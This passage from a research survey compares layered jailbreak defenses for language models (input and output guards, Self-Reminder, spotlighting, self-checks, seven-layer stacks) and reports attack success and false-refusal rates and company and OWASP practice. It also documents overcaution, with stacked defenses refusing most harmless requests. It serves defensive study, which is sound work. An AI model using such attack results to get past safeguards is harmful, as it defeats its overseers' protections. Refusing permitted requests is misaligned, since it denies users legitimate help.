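| Input and output | 94.6% | 96.7% | −7.8% | −10.2% |

The guards provided nearly all of the protection. Adding output guards to the reminder raised the share of attacks stopped from 18.1% to 83.7%, but adding the reminder to the output guards didn't change the share and lowered answer quality.

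That unchanged average includes gains and losses. With output guards in place, the reminder cut the success rate of an optimized suffix on GPT-3.5 from 11% to 2%. But it raised the rate from 9% to 15% for an attack in which another model rewrites the request and, on Vicuna, from 4% to 10% for a second optimized attack. Chance could explain some of these changes, since they are small and each test used 100 requests. Luo and Han also warn that a defense that rewrites the request can affect how an output guard judges the exchange.

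The reminder's gain in the last row, from 94.6% to 96.7%, is also uncertain. For two of the five attacks, the input guards alone stopped every attempt, yet the input and output guards together let through 1% to 3%. Adding guards can't unblock an attack, so the runs probably differed in some other way. With the reminder added, the success rates for those two attacks return to zero, which accounts for part of its apparent benefit.

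Two safety prompts sometimes work better together than their separate results suggest. One attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded on 96% of requests when the defense was Self-Reminder and on 99% when it was sample refusals. With both defenses, the attack succeeded on only 22% of requests when the sample refusals came first, and on 78% when the reminder came first. The same attack still succeeded on every request to Vicuna with the better order, and that pair of prompts lowered answer quality by 13.9%.

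On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, a stack of five guards and the reminder stopped every attack in the test. Without defenses, the two most effective attacks succeeded on 74% and 52% of requests. The stack also blocked 7.6% of XSTest's safe questions, none of which the undefended model had refused. The researchers chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, not against the stack.

### Two prompts and a check on the answer

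*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a three-part defense on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The parts are Self-Reminder, a prompt called spotlighting that marks the user's message as data rather than instructions, and a check in which the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context. The attacker had ten attempts at each request.

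| Defense | Qwen: fixed attacks | Qwen: ten attempts | Qwen: safe questions refused | Llama: fixed attacks | Llama: ten attempts | Llama: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| All three parts | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

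The researchers recorded every answer that the check replaced, so they could calculate how the two prompts would have performed without it. On Qwen, the two prompts together let through 18.3% of the fixed attacks, only two percentage points less than spotlighting alone. Adding the check lowered the rate to 9.7%. On Llama, the check lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

Spotlighting and the reminder fail on some of the same requests because both rely on the model following an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. With ten attempts on Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the reminder, which is only moderately higher than the reminder's 60% failure rate across all requests.

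Most of the extra refusals came from the prompts. The check caused only 16 of the full defense's 49 refusals of safe questions on Qwen, and 4 of 64 on Llama. The check alone might therefore offer a better trade-off, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test it without the prompts. On Llama with ten attempts, the full defense did only 4.7 points better than the reminder alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

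A model that judges its own answers can only catch harm it recognizes. This may be why the full defense worked much better on Llama than on Qwen, where the attacker still succeeded on 45% of requests.

The benefit of combining defenses also depends on how they are connected. If one layer activates another, a request that the first layer misses gets past both. In an earlier version of the defense, a classifier scored each request, and only those it flagged received the protective prompts. It classified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The later version removed the classifier and applied the prompts to every request.

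### Stacks of up to seven layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked whole stacks directly, which shows how well results for single defenses predict results for a stack. To calculate the predicted rate, they attacked each defense in the stack separately and took the share of requests that beat all of them. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna, where the rate without a defense was 74%. The "voting" defense is a version of SmoothLLM.

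| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two classifiers that read hidden states | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Hidden-state classifier and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token statistic and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six layers without the guard classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

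None of the four pairs of defenses did better than the stronger defense in the pair. Six layers together did better than the best single layer, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. The guard classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, accounted for almost all the protection in the full stack.

Randomness in the attack may explain much of the gap between the predicted and measured results. If two runs against the undefended model each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between their results, both succeed on about 67% of requests, which is close to the prediction for most of the pairs. Two defenses that did nothing would therefore appear to stop some attacks together that neither stopped alone.

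How much the safety prompt helped depended on the attack. It gave no protection against the main attack, which recombines a fixed set of sentences. Against a language model that reads the replies and rewrites its request, it cut the success rate from 22% to 7%, while the guard classifier only cut it to 19%. This second attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget, so a longer search might have beaten the prompt more often. On the better-trained Llama 2, however, the main attack succeeded 14.7% of the time without a defense, 5.3% with the prompt alone and 6.3% with the six-layer stack.

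As defenses were added, false refusals grew faster than protection. Undefended Vicuna refused 8% of harmless requests from JailbreakBench, and the safety prompt raised this to 39%. When the layers were run separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. It answered only two of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench. The safety prompt and the voting defense both change what the model writes, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

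Safety instructions can also backfire outside jailbreak tests. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an instruction to verify facts against the context raised a Mistral model's error rate from 30.3% to 71.2%. The context contained false claims, and the model had no other way to check them.

### What companies run

xAI, the developer of Grok, trains its model and writes its safety prompt to work together. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed passage at the start of the system prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy. The company includes the passage during safety training and in every deployment. It reports that this reduces the amount of training needed and makes the model less likely to invent nonexistent policies while it reasons. The training also teaches the model to rank the safety policy above the rest of the system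 prompt, and the system prompt above the user. Separate input filters block some narrow classes of harmful requests.

Most of the experiments added a reminder to a finished model. Here, the model was trained with the exact text it will receive in use, so testing it without that text would not measure the product people use.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for the underlying model. With reasoning turned on, it answered 7% of plainly worded harmful requests, and 2% when the user added a jailbreak. The jailbreaks may have made the requests easier to recognize as harmful. On harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 14%. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) calls training and instructing models to decline the company's "most basic safeguard" and adds stronger protections against the gravest risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

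xAI has continued to develop its safety training. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples that reason about the refusal policy, much as in deliberative alignment, followed by reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests.

The French company Mistral first offered developers an optional safety prompt and later added a moderation service, which uses a separate classifier. Anthropic combines trained refusals, the claude.ai system prompt and classifiers, including its constitutional classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider training and a system prompt enough for those models.

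### Official advice on system prompts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to use a system prompt as a security control. In its 2025 list of risks for language model applications, it recommends detecting harmful content with systems outside the model because prompt injection can override the system prompt. OWASP also prefers an independent check on the output, warning that a model won't always behave as its developers trained it to.

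Microsoft's guidance encourages developers to write safety instructions in the system message but warns that the model may not follow them. It recommends testing the instructions and adding other protections, such as filters.

Companies that build products on these models also have practical reasons. LY Corporation, the Japanese internet company that runs the messaging service LINE, gives its reasons in an engineering blog post, *Safety is a given, cost savings are a bonus*. The post argues that safety instructions make models refuse harmless requests, that their effect depends on where they appear in a long prompt, and that editing them can change how the rest of the product behaves. Much of its evidence on refusals comes from Llama 2 and early Mistral models, and Anthropic's tests on its own 2026 models found a far smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests.

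LY Corporation's points about running a service depend less on the age of the model. When a model refuses because of its system prompt, the company often can't tell which rule caused the refusal, but a guard can record the category and the version of the policy it applied. A company that switches to another model can keep the same guard but has to test and adjust its safety prompt again.
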